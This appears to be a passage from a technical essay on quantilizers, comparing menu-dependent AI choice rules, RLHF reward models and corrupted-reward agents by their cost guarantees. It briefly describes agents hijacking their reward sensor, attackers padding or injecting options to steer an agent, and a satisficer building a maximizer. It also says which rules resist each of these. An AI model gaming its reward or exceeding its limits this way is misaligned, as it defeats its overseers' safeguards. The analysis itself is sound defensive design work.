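A quantilizer can avoid both problems by drawing once from the base distribution over complete plans and then carrying out the plan it drew, so that the shape of the tree no longer matters. In the restaurant example, it would draw A or B and go wherever that dish is served. In the example with E, half the time it would draw C, and it would then decline E and take C.

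The drawback is that the agent's choice among A to D now depends on whether it has already declined E. In his third step, Hammond assumes that the agent chooses from S as it would if S were the whole problem. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by Gustafsson, defends this assumption under the name Decision-Tree Separability. Under this assumption, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so options it has already turned down don't matter.

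A quantilizer has a reason to reject Decision-Tree Separability that most choosers lack. Its cost guarantee covers only one draw, so it should already plan once to stay within the guarantee. Hammond's and Ahmed's arguments therefore count against a quantilizer that draws again at every step, but not against one that draws a single plan, although its choices still depend on the menu it faces at the start.

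### Money pumps

Gustafsson uses money pumps to test requirements of rationality. A money-pump argument shows that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole setup in advance. His opening example is a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a dean $20 for each swap.

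A professor who foresaw this would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to let the professor keep contract A. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the professor refuses that too, C in exchange for A. Reasoning backward, the professor would accept C at the last step. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, so the professor would accept B. This means that refusing to pay at the start would lead to B, and since the professor would rather keep A and make the small payment than end up with B, the professor pays.

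Whether this can happen to a quantilizer depends on what its preferences are. Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to rank two things in a certain way when comparing them. An agent can have this disposition without storing the ranking if it has a procedure for producing it, just as a calculator can add without storing every sum. A quantilizer's utility function is such a procedure, and it ranks everything by expected utility. By this definition, a quantilizer satisfies the axioms that Gustafsson's book defends. Those axioms constrain its preferences, and a quantilizer is unusual in how it gets from preferences to choices.

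Ahmed and many economists instead infer an agent's preferences from its choices between two options. If a quantilizer never takes Y when X is the only alternative, it prefers X to Y. These preferences agree with its utility function, so they can't form a cycle like the professor's. But on many pairs a quantilizer might take either option, and this usually remains true if one of them is made slightly worse. That resembles what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, in which an agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

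Gustafsson also has a money pump against preferential gaps. The agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and a slightly worse version of A. If it moves on and takes the worse A, it ends up with something worse than the A it could have kept. He admits that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent may well take B. To force the worse outcome, he adds more offers and assumes that the agent avoids any path that could end in something worse when the alternative carries no such risk. A quantilizer doesn't reliably satisfy this assumption, because it sometimes takes options it ranks lower.

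A quantilizer can still lose money more simply, by taking a bad trade, as in the earlier example of paying a dollar to swap mugs. That breaks Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, which says it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. But violating independence doesn't cause the loss. With fixed weights, an imitator (q = 1) satisfies all three independence conditions. Yet if keeping the mug and swapping it have equal weight, the imitator pays for the swap half the time, while a 0.5-quantilizer given the same options never does.

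Losing money in this way is a sign that the agent sometimes chooses lower-ranked options, as does every rule that spreads its choices across unequal options. A money pump argument against quantilizers would therefore also be an argument against Luce's formula. Menu dependence makes the losses worse only when a trader can add filler offers until the agent starts accepting bad ones.

Gustafsson doesn't mind that such situations may be rare, because he thinks rationality shouldn't depend on luck. But a designer may reasonably care how often they arise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and suggest that AI systems built as tools could have preferences that are coherent only locally. On that view, the designer should ask whether the inconsistency makes the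 system worse at its job.

### When a menu-dependent choice makes sense

Amartya Sen went further in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), calling the idea of judging a set of choices by its internal consistency "essentially confused" because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing the chooser's aims, values or norms. Sen (1995) answers yes to the question in his title, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*

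*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses Sen's example of a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also offered. This violates contraction consistency if only size matters, but it makes sense if the guest doesn't want to look greedy.

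The other example goes back to Luce and the game theorist Howard Raiffa in 1957. A customer orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Having frog's legs on the menu suggests that the kitchen is skilled enough to cook a good steak. Sen calls this the epistemic value of the menu.

Critics reply that these examples describe the options incompletely. To a polite guest, taking the medium slice when it is the largest is a different option from taking it when a larger one is left, and the inconsistency disappears once the two are described separately. Without a limit, anybody could excuse any choice this way, so Gustafsson allows two outcomes to count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. For example, someone may stay at home rather than go to Rome, yet go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because staying at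 home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. The mere fact that the alternative was mountaineering would not be enough to make staying at home a different outcome.

A defender of quantilizers therefore needs to say what E changes about A and C that matters. Politeness doesn't provide an answer, since the guest avoids the largest slice because it is the largest, whereas a quantilizer always gives its top option as much probability as the cap allows.

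The frog's legs example comes closer, because a new option can be evidence about the hidden costs of the old ones. If the restaurant in the dinner example adds an allergen-free tasting menu, that suggests the original isn't safe for everyone. Adding the new menu does lower the quantilizer's cap on the original, but this fits the evidence only by accident. A basket of bread with the same weight would lower the cap just as much, because a quantilizer responds only to a new option's weight and rank.

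Rules that choose by position are a better comparison. Kalai and colleagues describe a voter who orders the candidates from left to right and picks the median. Adding two candidates on the far left moves the median to the left, so the voter may switch from one original candidate to another. In 1999, Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu identified the axioms that characterize this rule.

A quantilizer is a random version of such a rule. It is equivalent to drawing a number t at random between 0 and q, then taking the option a fraction t of the way down the base distribution, starting from the best. With an odd number of equally weighted options, a draw just below one half picks the median.

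Kalai and colleagues suggest that the median voter may be balancing two opposed considerations. Quantilizing also does this, balancing the utility function against the risk that the options it ranks highest are bad in ways it doesn't measure. But the comparison raises a problem for both rules. A voter who wants a compromise has reason to follow the median when it moves if candidates stand only when they have supporters, but not if anyone can put a name on the ballot.

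Kalai and colleagues also offer a way to explain inconsistent choices without knowing the chooser's aims. They suppose that the chooser has several rankings and uses one on each menu, then count how many rankings are needed to explain the choices. The Luce and Raiffa customer needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The fewer the rankings, the more meaningful the explanation. For N options, always taking the second-best requires log₂N rankings, rounded up, so 10 are enough for 1,000 options. The median rule requires more than N − 6√N. With 10,000 options, that is over 9,400 rankings, so many that they explain almost nothing about the choices.

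When the weights are equal, some of a 0.5-quantilizer's draws follow the median rule, so switching between rankings does not explain a quantilizer's choices either. A quantilizer uses the same ranking throughout, and the menu changes how much probability it can put on each option under the caps.

### Choosing between lotteries

This suggests another defense of the quantilizer. A quantilizer chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to the actions, and it always chooses the one with the highest expected utility among those that respect the caps. The inconsistency may come from treating the quantilizer as choosing between actions.

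The table applies this to the running example, with q = 0.2. A cap above 1 doesn't restrict anything, so the table lists it as "none".

| Option | Cap without E | Chosen lottery | Cap with E | Chosen lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | none | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| D | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| E | – | – | none | 0 |

Without E, the quantilizer could have chosen the second lottery but chose the first, which has an expected utility of 3.5 rather than 2.75. Adding E halves the caps on A and B, which shrinks the set of allowed lotteries over A to D and excludes the first lottery. Contraction consistency requires the same choice from a smaller set only if the chosen lottery is still in it, so the quantilizer doesn't violate it here. Its choices among lotteries can never violate it, because the quantilizer maximizes the same function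 every time.

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) take a similar approach to random choice, modeling people who weigh the value of better outcomes against the cost of making their choices less random. The resulting rule satisfies only a relaxed version of the independence condition, and they call such people "rationally imprecise". But maximizing over lotteries doesn't have to break independence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Boltzmann rationality, which makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its expected utility. This rule can also be justified as an optimum under constraints, and it satisfies Luce's condition.

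The reply is therefore correct but proves little by itself. Sen showed in later work that any rule that first forbids some options and then takes the best of the rest makes the same choices as a rule that forbids nothing but ranks the options differently on each menu. If moving the menu dependence from the ranking into the constraint were enough to make a rule rational, almost any behavior would count as rational. Switching from apple pie to brownies would be rational for anyone with a private rule against apple pie whenever crème caramel was available. A defense of a quantilizer has to explain why E should tighten the caps on A and B.

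### What the designer knows about hidden costs

The caps exist to limit the expected cost of whatever the utility function leaves out, and how tight they should be depends on what the designer knows about that cost. Suppose the designer knows that an action drawn from some trusted distribution has an expected cost of at most k. The highest expected cost a lottery could then have is k times the largest ratio between an action's probability in the lottery and its probability in the trusted distribution. By choosing q = 0.2 in the running example, the designer has accepted a limit of 5k.

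| Lottery | Expected utility | Highest cost if the designer trusts the distribution over A to D | Highest cost if the designer trusts only the distribution over A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 3.5 | 5k | 10k |
| Quarter A, quarter B, half C | 2.75 | 2.5k | 5k |

Suppose the designer has good evidence that ordinary behavior on the menu from A to D has low costs. That evidence still holds when E appears, provided that E doesn't affect how costly the other options are. Choosing A or B half the time each is still certain to cost no more than 5k. But a quantilizer stops choosing this way once E is added, which lowers expected utility by 0.75 and tightens the limit to 2.5k. The designer never asked for that tighter limit, and would have set q to 0.4 from the beginning if they had wanted it.

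The reply about lotteries fails in this situation. The lotteries that the designer knows to be safe enough are still available after E is added, yet the quantilizer switches to a lottery that it rejected before. This violates contraction consistency at the level of lotteries too.

Now suppose the designer's evidence is only about the menu with all five options. For example, the actions might be treatments at a clinic, and E might be doing nothing, which staff do in half of all cases. If the clinic's records show low average harm, that could be because doing nothing is harmless. The other four options could then have an average harm of up to 2k, and choosing A and B half the time each could cause an average harm of 10k. The tighter caps are the right ones because they keep average harm within 5k, even though they lower expected utility.

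But the tighter caps would then be right even when E isn't available. If the clinic tells its staff that they must always treat the patient, the designer gets no new evidence that the treatments are safe. Yet removing E doubles the caps on A and B, and the quantilizer goes back to a lottery that might cost 10k.

So if neither the hidden costs nor the designer's knowledge of them changes with the menu, a quantilizer makes a mistake on one of the two menus. If the evidence covers A to D, the quantilizer is too cautious when E is available. If the evidence covers only A to E, it is too bold when E is missing. This objection is stronger than Chernoff's because it relies only on the designer's purpose in choosing the rule.

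A defender can answer that the hidden costs often do change with the options available. Suppose E is calling an ambulance, and the utility function ranks it last because it measures only speed and price. When there is no ambulance, treating the patient at home may do little harm compared with the other options, but when there is one, it could lead to an avoidable death. Records from places without ambulances would then not show how bad home treatment is in places that have them. The only useful guide would be what people do when they can call an ambulance, and a quantilizer should take its caps from that. Gustafsson's test would allow home treatment with and without an ambulance available to count as different outcomes, since it is rational to care whether help was available.

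A designer might also want a relative standard instead of a fixed limit on cost. Negligence law uses roughly this kind of standard, comparing a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. If ordinary people get a harmless new option and half of them take it, the standard rises for everyone. Likewise, an agent whose expected cost must never exceed five times that of ordinary behavior in its current circumstances should become more cautious. A relative standard is the kind of outside aim Sen had in mind, and it makes the menu dependence part of what the designer wants.

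Both defenses need the base distribution to reflect what people do on the current menu. They work best when the designer observes ordinary behavior, and the harm it causes, separately on each menu. Even then, a decoy can shift what people choose without changing how harmful any option is. The defenses are much weaker for fixed weights, where the designer conditions a single distribution on the available options. Conditioning provides no new evidence about harm, so there is no reason for the caps on A and B to change when E is added, unless E itself changes how harmful the other options are or the designer wants a relative standard.

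## Choosing a rule that restores independence, and what it costs

When the designer's evidence about harm comes from one menu and E doesn't change that evidence, a rule that doesn't depend on E is better than a quantilizer. Each such rule lacks something a quantilizer provides, though, and two common substitutes for a quantilizer also depend on E.

The table runs the example through six rules, assuming fixed weights. Each cell gives an option's probability before and after E joins the menu.

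| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Best of 5 draws | 0.410 → 0.226 | 0.263 → 0.183 | 0.296 → 0.353 | 0.031 → 0.206 | 0.031 |
| Exponential reweighting, budget ln 5 | 0.820 → 0.632 | 0.117 → 0.162 | 0.050 → 0.125 | 0.012 → 0.053 | 0.027 |
| Exponential reweighting, strength 1 | 0.494 → 0.453 | 0.182 → 0.167 | 0.201 → 0.184 | 0.123 → 0.113 | 0.083 |
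| Utility level of 3 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Fixed caps from A to D | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

### Best of N draws

Taking the best of N draws from the base distribution approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/N, so five draws correspond to q = 0.2. Under both rules, an action's probability is at most N times its base probability.

Let L be the combined weight of an option and everything that ranks below it. The rule picks the option when all N draws come from this group and at least one of them is the option itself. With w as its weight and W as the total, this gives

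P = (L^N − (L − w)^N) / W^N.

For C on the original menu, this is (8⁵ − 5⁵)/10⁵ = 0.296. Adding E increases both L and W by 10, which raises C's probability to 0.353 and D's more than sixfold. So best of N violates regularity and the ratio condition. It satisfies contraction consistency, but only because every option with any weight has some chance of being chosen.

By the same formula, adding a better option, F, preserves the ratios among the old options. F raises W but doesn't change L for any old option, so all four old probabilities shrink by the same factor, (10/11)⁵ = 0.62. With an exact quantilizer, most of the lost probability comes from B. Best of N is therefore closer to independence than the exact quantilizer it approximates, but padding still affects it.

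### Exponential reweighting

Another way to favor good options without always taking the best is to multiply each base probability by an exponential of expected utility, then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

P(a) ∝ γ(a) × e^(sU(a)).

The number s is the strength. At s = 0 the rule matches the base distribution, and as s grows it approaches a maximizer. When the base probabilities are equal, the rule is the Boltzmann rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe.

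The rule gives the best available trade-off between expected utility and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base distribution. KL divergence is the average of ln(P(a)/γ(a)) over the actions the rule picks. It is zero when the rule copies the base distribution and grows as the rule differs more from it. A designer can fix either the strength or the KL divergence, but only a fixed strength gives independence.

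Suppose the designer sets a budget of ln 5, a natural counterpart to q = 0.2 because a 0.2-quantilizer keeps ln(P(a)/γ(a)) at or below ln 5 for every action, while the budget limits only its average. On the original menu, the rule reaches its budget at a strength of about 1.94. Adding E halves the base probability of each old option, so any lottery that never picks E has ln 2 more KL divergence. To stay within the budget, the strength has to fall to about 1.36. B, C and D all become more likely, which violates regularity. Contraction consistency holds here but not on every menu. If only A and C are available, A has a base probability of 0.25, so the budget lets the rule pick A every time and C gets zero probability. Adding E then gives C a positive probability.

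If the strength s and each option's weight w are fixed, then w × e^(sU) is also a fixed weight, and the rule is Luce's formula with these new weights. It therefore satisfies all three conditions. At s = 1, adding E lowers the probabilities of A, B, C and D by the same proportion, 8%, which is also the probability E gets.

The rule that restores independence loses the quantilizer's cost guarantee. At s = 1, A is 4.9 times as likely as under the base distribution when the menu excludes E and 9.1 times as likely when it includes E, and adding more filler options raises the multiple further. If expected utilities always lie between 0 and 4, the multiple is at most e^(4s), so keeping it within 5 on every menu requires s to be at most 0.40. On the menu A to D, s = 0.40 gives an expected utility of 2.26, compared with 3.5 for the quantilizer and 1.8 for plain imitation.

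The rule also depends on how large the utilities are, whereas a quantilizer uses only their order. Overrating an option by 2 units multiplies its odds against every other option by e^(2s), even if it already ranked first. This is a serious drawback when the utility function may overrate some options by a lot.

### What happens when people's choices don't satisfy Luce's condition

Developers already use a version of this rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people choose their favorite among several answers, and developers fit a reward model that scores answers to match those choices. They then tune the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLHF and IIA* that the ideal solution to this tuning problem is exponential reweighting of the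 starting model at a fixed strength.

Their criticism concerns the reward model, which applies Luce's formula to people's choices by treating each answer's chance of being someone's favorite as proportional to the exponential of its reward. People's choices between texts don't follow this formula, because almost any text has near-equivalents that compete with it, as the red and blue buses do.

Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. If each menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The reward model then gives the unpopular kind a higher reward, and a chatbot tuned to maximize reward gives the answer that only 40% want. If each menu has one answer of each kind, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model ranks them correctly.

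Xu and colleagues use a simple model with two groups of people to derive how much support the popular kind of answer needs to avoid this. Suppose the starting model writes all the answers, and 80% of them are of the popular kind. The popular kind then needs the support of at least 60% of people when menus have three answers and 66% when they have four, compared with 50% for pairs. The more often the starting model gives the popular answer, the higher the threshold for menus of more than two answers.

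They also tested this on a real reward model, using a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also replaced human judges, and was prompted to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. With one answer from each model per menu, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. With one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it did worse than chance. Luce's formula predicts this, because three GPT-4 answers that split 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. With only one question and simulated judges, the test can't show how often this happens in practice, and they note that the flaw is not pronounced with the usual method of comparing pairs.

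Training on pairs doesn't help if a method treats the chatbot's own probabilities as Luce weights. Suppose 60% of people prefer idea A to idea B, and there are 10 ways to express A and 100 ways to express B. Matching people's choices requires each text expressing A to be 1.5 times as likely as each text expressing B. But B has ten times as many texts, so the chatbot expresses A only 13% of the time. A base distribution from such a model would favor ideas that can be expressed in more ways.

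Later work found that the standard method has problems with pairs too. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that when people disagree, adding near-duplicates of an answer to the data can substantially change the reward model, because an answer's reward depends on its average win rate against all the other answers in the data. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others, which requires a measure of resemblance.

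Adding an answer that is nobody's favorite can also change which answer gets the highest reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of five people prefer blue to red. Then green is added as an option. The two who prefer red rank green second, and the other three rank it last. Counting wins over all pairs gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to the pairs ranks red first, although the same three people still prefer blue. This violates Arrow's condition from voting theory rather than Luce's. The paper proposes replacing the reward model with a voting method called maximal lotteries, which would choose blue here. However, that method returns probabilities for the answers, not a utility function that a quantilizer could use.

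If the utility function is learned from RLHF data, options in the training data can change the ranking before a quantilizer uses it. No rule in the table can correct that, since they all take the utility function as given.

A developer can drop Luce's condition from the reward model, but doing so requires different data. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which someone who likes one answer may be more likely to like a similar one. It proves that no number of pairwise comparisons is enough to learn these correlations. For example, if all the answers are equally good on average, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. Choices from menus of three are enough. To replace a model built on Luce's condition, a developer therefore needs data from the longer menus that mislead it.

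How much this matters depends on how similar the options are. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Luce's condition implies that a single score per model should predict every matchup, but such scores underestimated how clearly people preferred one version of a model to another. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved the errors in the odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Errors like these would hardly affect a rule that uses only the ranking, but they would affect exponential reweighting, which uses the size of the gaps between scores.

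### A fixed utility level

A designer can also set a fixed utility level and have the agent draw from the part of the base distribution that reaches it. With a level of 3, A and B qualify and each gets half the probability. E doesn't qualify, so adding it changes nothing. F qualifies, so adding it gives F, A and B a third each. As long as the weights are fixed, the rule is Luce's formula with the weights of the options below the level set to zero, so it satisfies all three conditions.

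Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use this rule for agents whose reward signal may be wrong in some states, such as a robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They call it a quantilising agent, although it uses a fixed reward threshold rather than a fixed fraction. In the simple version, the agent visits every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there.

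Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most a fraction f of the states have a wrong reward, and for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a state with a wrong reward is then at most f/(1 − δ), and every other state the agent might pick is worth at least δ, so its expected true reward is at least δ(1 − f/(1 − δ)). This bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand has a wrong reward, the agent's expected true reward is at least about 0.94. Under similar conditions, agents that maximize either the observed reward or their best estimate of the true one can get almost no reward.

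The designer must keep the level fixed when the menu changes. With one bad state in 100, the best level is 0.9. If someone adds 300 worthless states and the designer recalculates, the level rises to 0.95. States with rewards between 0.9 and 0.95 drop out, and the remaining ones become more likely, which violates regularity. The guarantee also fails because there are now too many poor states.

Everitt and colleagues also compare their agent with soft-max, which is exponential reweighting with equal weights. In their example, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and many actions lead to a state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. Soft-max almost always ends up in the worthless state, whatever its strength, while their agent goes there half the time. Most of this advantage comes from counting states instead of actions, because their agent would do no better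 than soft-max if it drew uniformly from the actions. The example is therefore better evidence about how to list the options than about which rule to use.

One drawback of a fixed level is that sometimes no option on the menu reaches it. Everitt and colleagues' more general agent then stops and returns "Failed because δ too high." A designer could instead have the agent imitate the base distribution or take a default action. Neither fallback violates the independence conditions, but falling back on a quantilizer would bring back the original problem.

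The more serious drawback is that the rule doesn't cap the probability of any single action. If only one action reaches the level, the agent takes it every time, however rare it is in the base distribution. In the dinner example, suppose the level is the expected utility of the fish. On the full menu, the agent orders the tasting menu 6.7% of the time. If the curry and fish sell out, it always orders the tasting menu, and its expected harm is 100, the same as a maximizer's. Like a satisficer, the agent might also build a maximizer to reach the level.

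Limiting the number of draws restores the cap. The agent draws up to N actions, takes the first that reaches the level, and takes a default action if none does. No action except the default can then be more than N times as likely as under the base distribution. With N = 5 and a level of 3, A and B each have a probability of 0.336 on the original menu, and the default has 0.328. After E joins, A and B have 0.205 each and the default has 0.590. The ratio between A and B doesn't change. Adding options can't make any existing option more likely, only the default, so someone who adds filler can make the agent less useful but can't steer it towards C. This rule is also no harder to build than best of N.

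### Fixed caps

To stop the quota from growing with the menu, the designer can calculate the caps once, on a reference menu, and reuse them on all other menus. The agent fills them from the best available option down, as a quantilizer does. If it runs out of options before the probabilities add up to 1, the remaining probability goes to a default action.

With A to D as the reference menu and q = 0.2, the caps are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The agent chooses A and B half the time each, whether or not E is available. If the menu has only A, the agent takes A half the time and the default half the time, whereas a quantilizer would always take A.

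To prove regularity, let K(x) be the cap on option x, and let S(x) be the sum of the caps of the better options on the menu, with ties broken by a fixed order the designer chooses. The probability of choosing x is min(K(x), max(0, 1 − S(x))).

1. Adding a worse option changes neither K(x) nor S(x), so x's probability stays the same.
2. Adding a better option raises S(x), so x's probability stays the same or falls.
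3. The default gets whatever remains after every cap is full. Adding an option can only reduce this.

No option ever gains from an addition, which is regularity, and contraction consistency follows from it.

On any menu of reference options, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action except the default, where γ is the reference distribution. As with a quantilizer, this means the expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under γ, plus the probability of the default times its cost. If the default is harmless, this bound is Taylor's guarantee, and removing options can't weaken it.

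The guarantee also holds when the agent chooses in stages, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee can fail. Whichever smaller menu the agent reaches, it takes a with probability at most K(a), so its overall chance of taking a is also at most K(a). The bounds for separate decisions still add up, as they do for a quantilizer.

The ratio condition still fails. Suppose F joins the menu with a cap of 0.5, the same as A's and B's. The agent now chooses F and A half the time each and never B, although A and B were equally likely before. The agent also still violates expansion consistency in the earlier example of two restaurants. It chooses C half the time at either one, but never when all four dishes are on one menu.

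Fixed caps need a default that is safe in every situation where the agent might use it. "Ask the user" may qualify for a dinner assistant, but doing nothing may be dangerous for an agent that is driving a car. Someone must also set a cap for each new option. With fixed weights, the designer can automate this by dividing each new option's weight by the original quota, which is 2 here. But every new cap loosens the guarantee, because the factor in the guarantee is the sum of the caps, which is 5 for A to D. Ten new options like F would raise the sum to 10, and the agent's expected cost could then be ten times that of the enlarged distribution. A near-copy of A should share A's cap, since otherwise the two together could be twice as likely as A was.

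### Which rules still yield to injection

The next table assumes fixed weights. "Holds" means a rule satisfies the condition on every menu, not only in the running example. The last column gives the probability that each rule picks a fifth option, added to A through D, that has a 2% share of the base distribution and a utility of 5.

| Rule | Contraction consistency | Regularity | Ratio condition | Limit on one action | Injected option |
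|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2-quantilizer | fails | fails | fails | 5 × current base | 0.10 |
| Best of 5 draws | holds | fails | fails | 5 × current base | 0.10 |
| Reweighting, budget ln 5 | fails | fails | fails | no fixed multiple | 0.39 |
| Reweighting, strength 1 | holds | holds | holds | depends on range of utilities | 0.22 |
| Utility level of 3 | holds | holds | holds | none | 0.09 |
| First of 5 draws to reach level 3 | holds, except for default | holds, except for default | holds, except for default | 5 × current base | 0.07 |
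| Fixed caps from A to D | holds | holds | fails | 5 × reference base | 0 until it has a cap |

Restoring independence doesn't protect against injection, because the danger is that the agent picks the injected option itself. Exponential reweighting at a fixed strength is the most vulnerable. If the injected option's utility is 10 instead of 5, its probability rises from 0.22 to 0.98. The budget version is safer against injection, because a budget of ln 5 can't raise the probability of an option with a 2% share above 0.58, however high its utility.

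Under the rules that use a utility level, an attacker gains nothing by claiming a higher utility than the level requires, and never gains complete control while A or B is available. An injected option with a 20% share is certain to be chosen by the quantilizer but has a probability of only 0.56 under the fixed level. Fixed caps keep injected options out entirely if a person approves each new cap. If the caps are set automatically from the weights, an option with a 2% share has a probability of 0.10 and one with a 20% share is certain to be chosen, as with a quantilizer.

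### Choosing a rule for each source of base distribution

If the base distribution is fixed in advance, a quantilizer ignores new options, and only removing options can break independence. The designer should use fixed probability caps instead of renormalizing. When the soup sells out, the dinner assistant still orders the tasting menu with probability 0.08, rather than 0.133, and its expected harm stays at 8. The caps have no downside until so few options remain that the agent needs the default.

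For fixed weights, fixed caps are also the best choice if there is a safe default. The reference menu should be the one for which the designer has evidence about harm. If the evidence covers A to E, the caps for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent still chooses C half the time when E is unavailable. If no default is safe, an ordinary quantilizer is probably better than a fixed utility level, because padding only makes the quantilizer more cautious, while a fixed level can make the agent certain to choose a rare action. The designer should then track how much of the base distribution lies below the selection, since an increase in that share has the same effect as raising q. Exponential reweighting at a fixed strength makes sense only if the utilities have known limits and the designer trusts their sizes as well as their order.

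Independence is harder to restore when the base distribution comes from watching people choose from each menu, because rules that ignore padding under fixed weights can then react to it. If the poor copy of A that took half of A's weight has a utility of 0, B's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.667 with a utility level of 3, and from 0.182 to 0.240 with reweighting at strength 1. Only caps set before the copy appeared leave B's probability unchanged. But when a new option changes how harmful the others are, as the ambulance did, the caps ought to change, and an ordinary quantilizer is the better choice. A designer who can't tell which case applies could give each action the smaller of its fixed cap and its current one. This satisfies both cost guarantees if the default is safe, but it breaks regularity, because padding still tightens the current caps.

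When a language model supplies the base distribution, the prompt matters more than the rule. A prompt that doesn't list the options brings the model closest to giving each option a fixed weight. If the prompt has to list the options, the designer should average over many orders. Buchanan and Foster found that the models with the strongest position bias, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B, also had the largest violations of independence, so reducing the bias may also reduce the violations. Taking the first of N samples that reaches a fixed level is better than taking the best of N if the designer has a safe default and can set a level that means the same thing across tasks. Without such a level, best of N still caps each option's probability at N times its current base probability.
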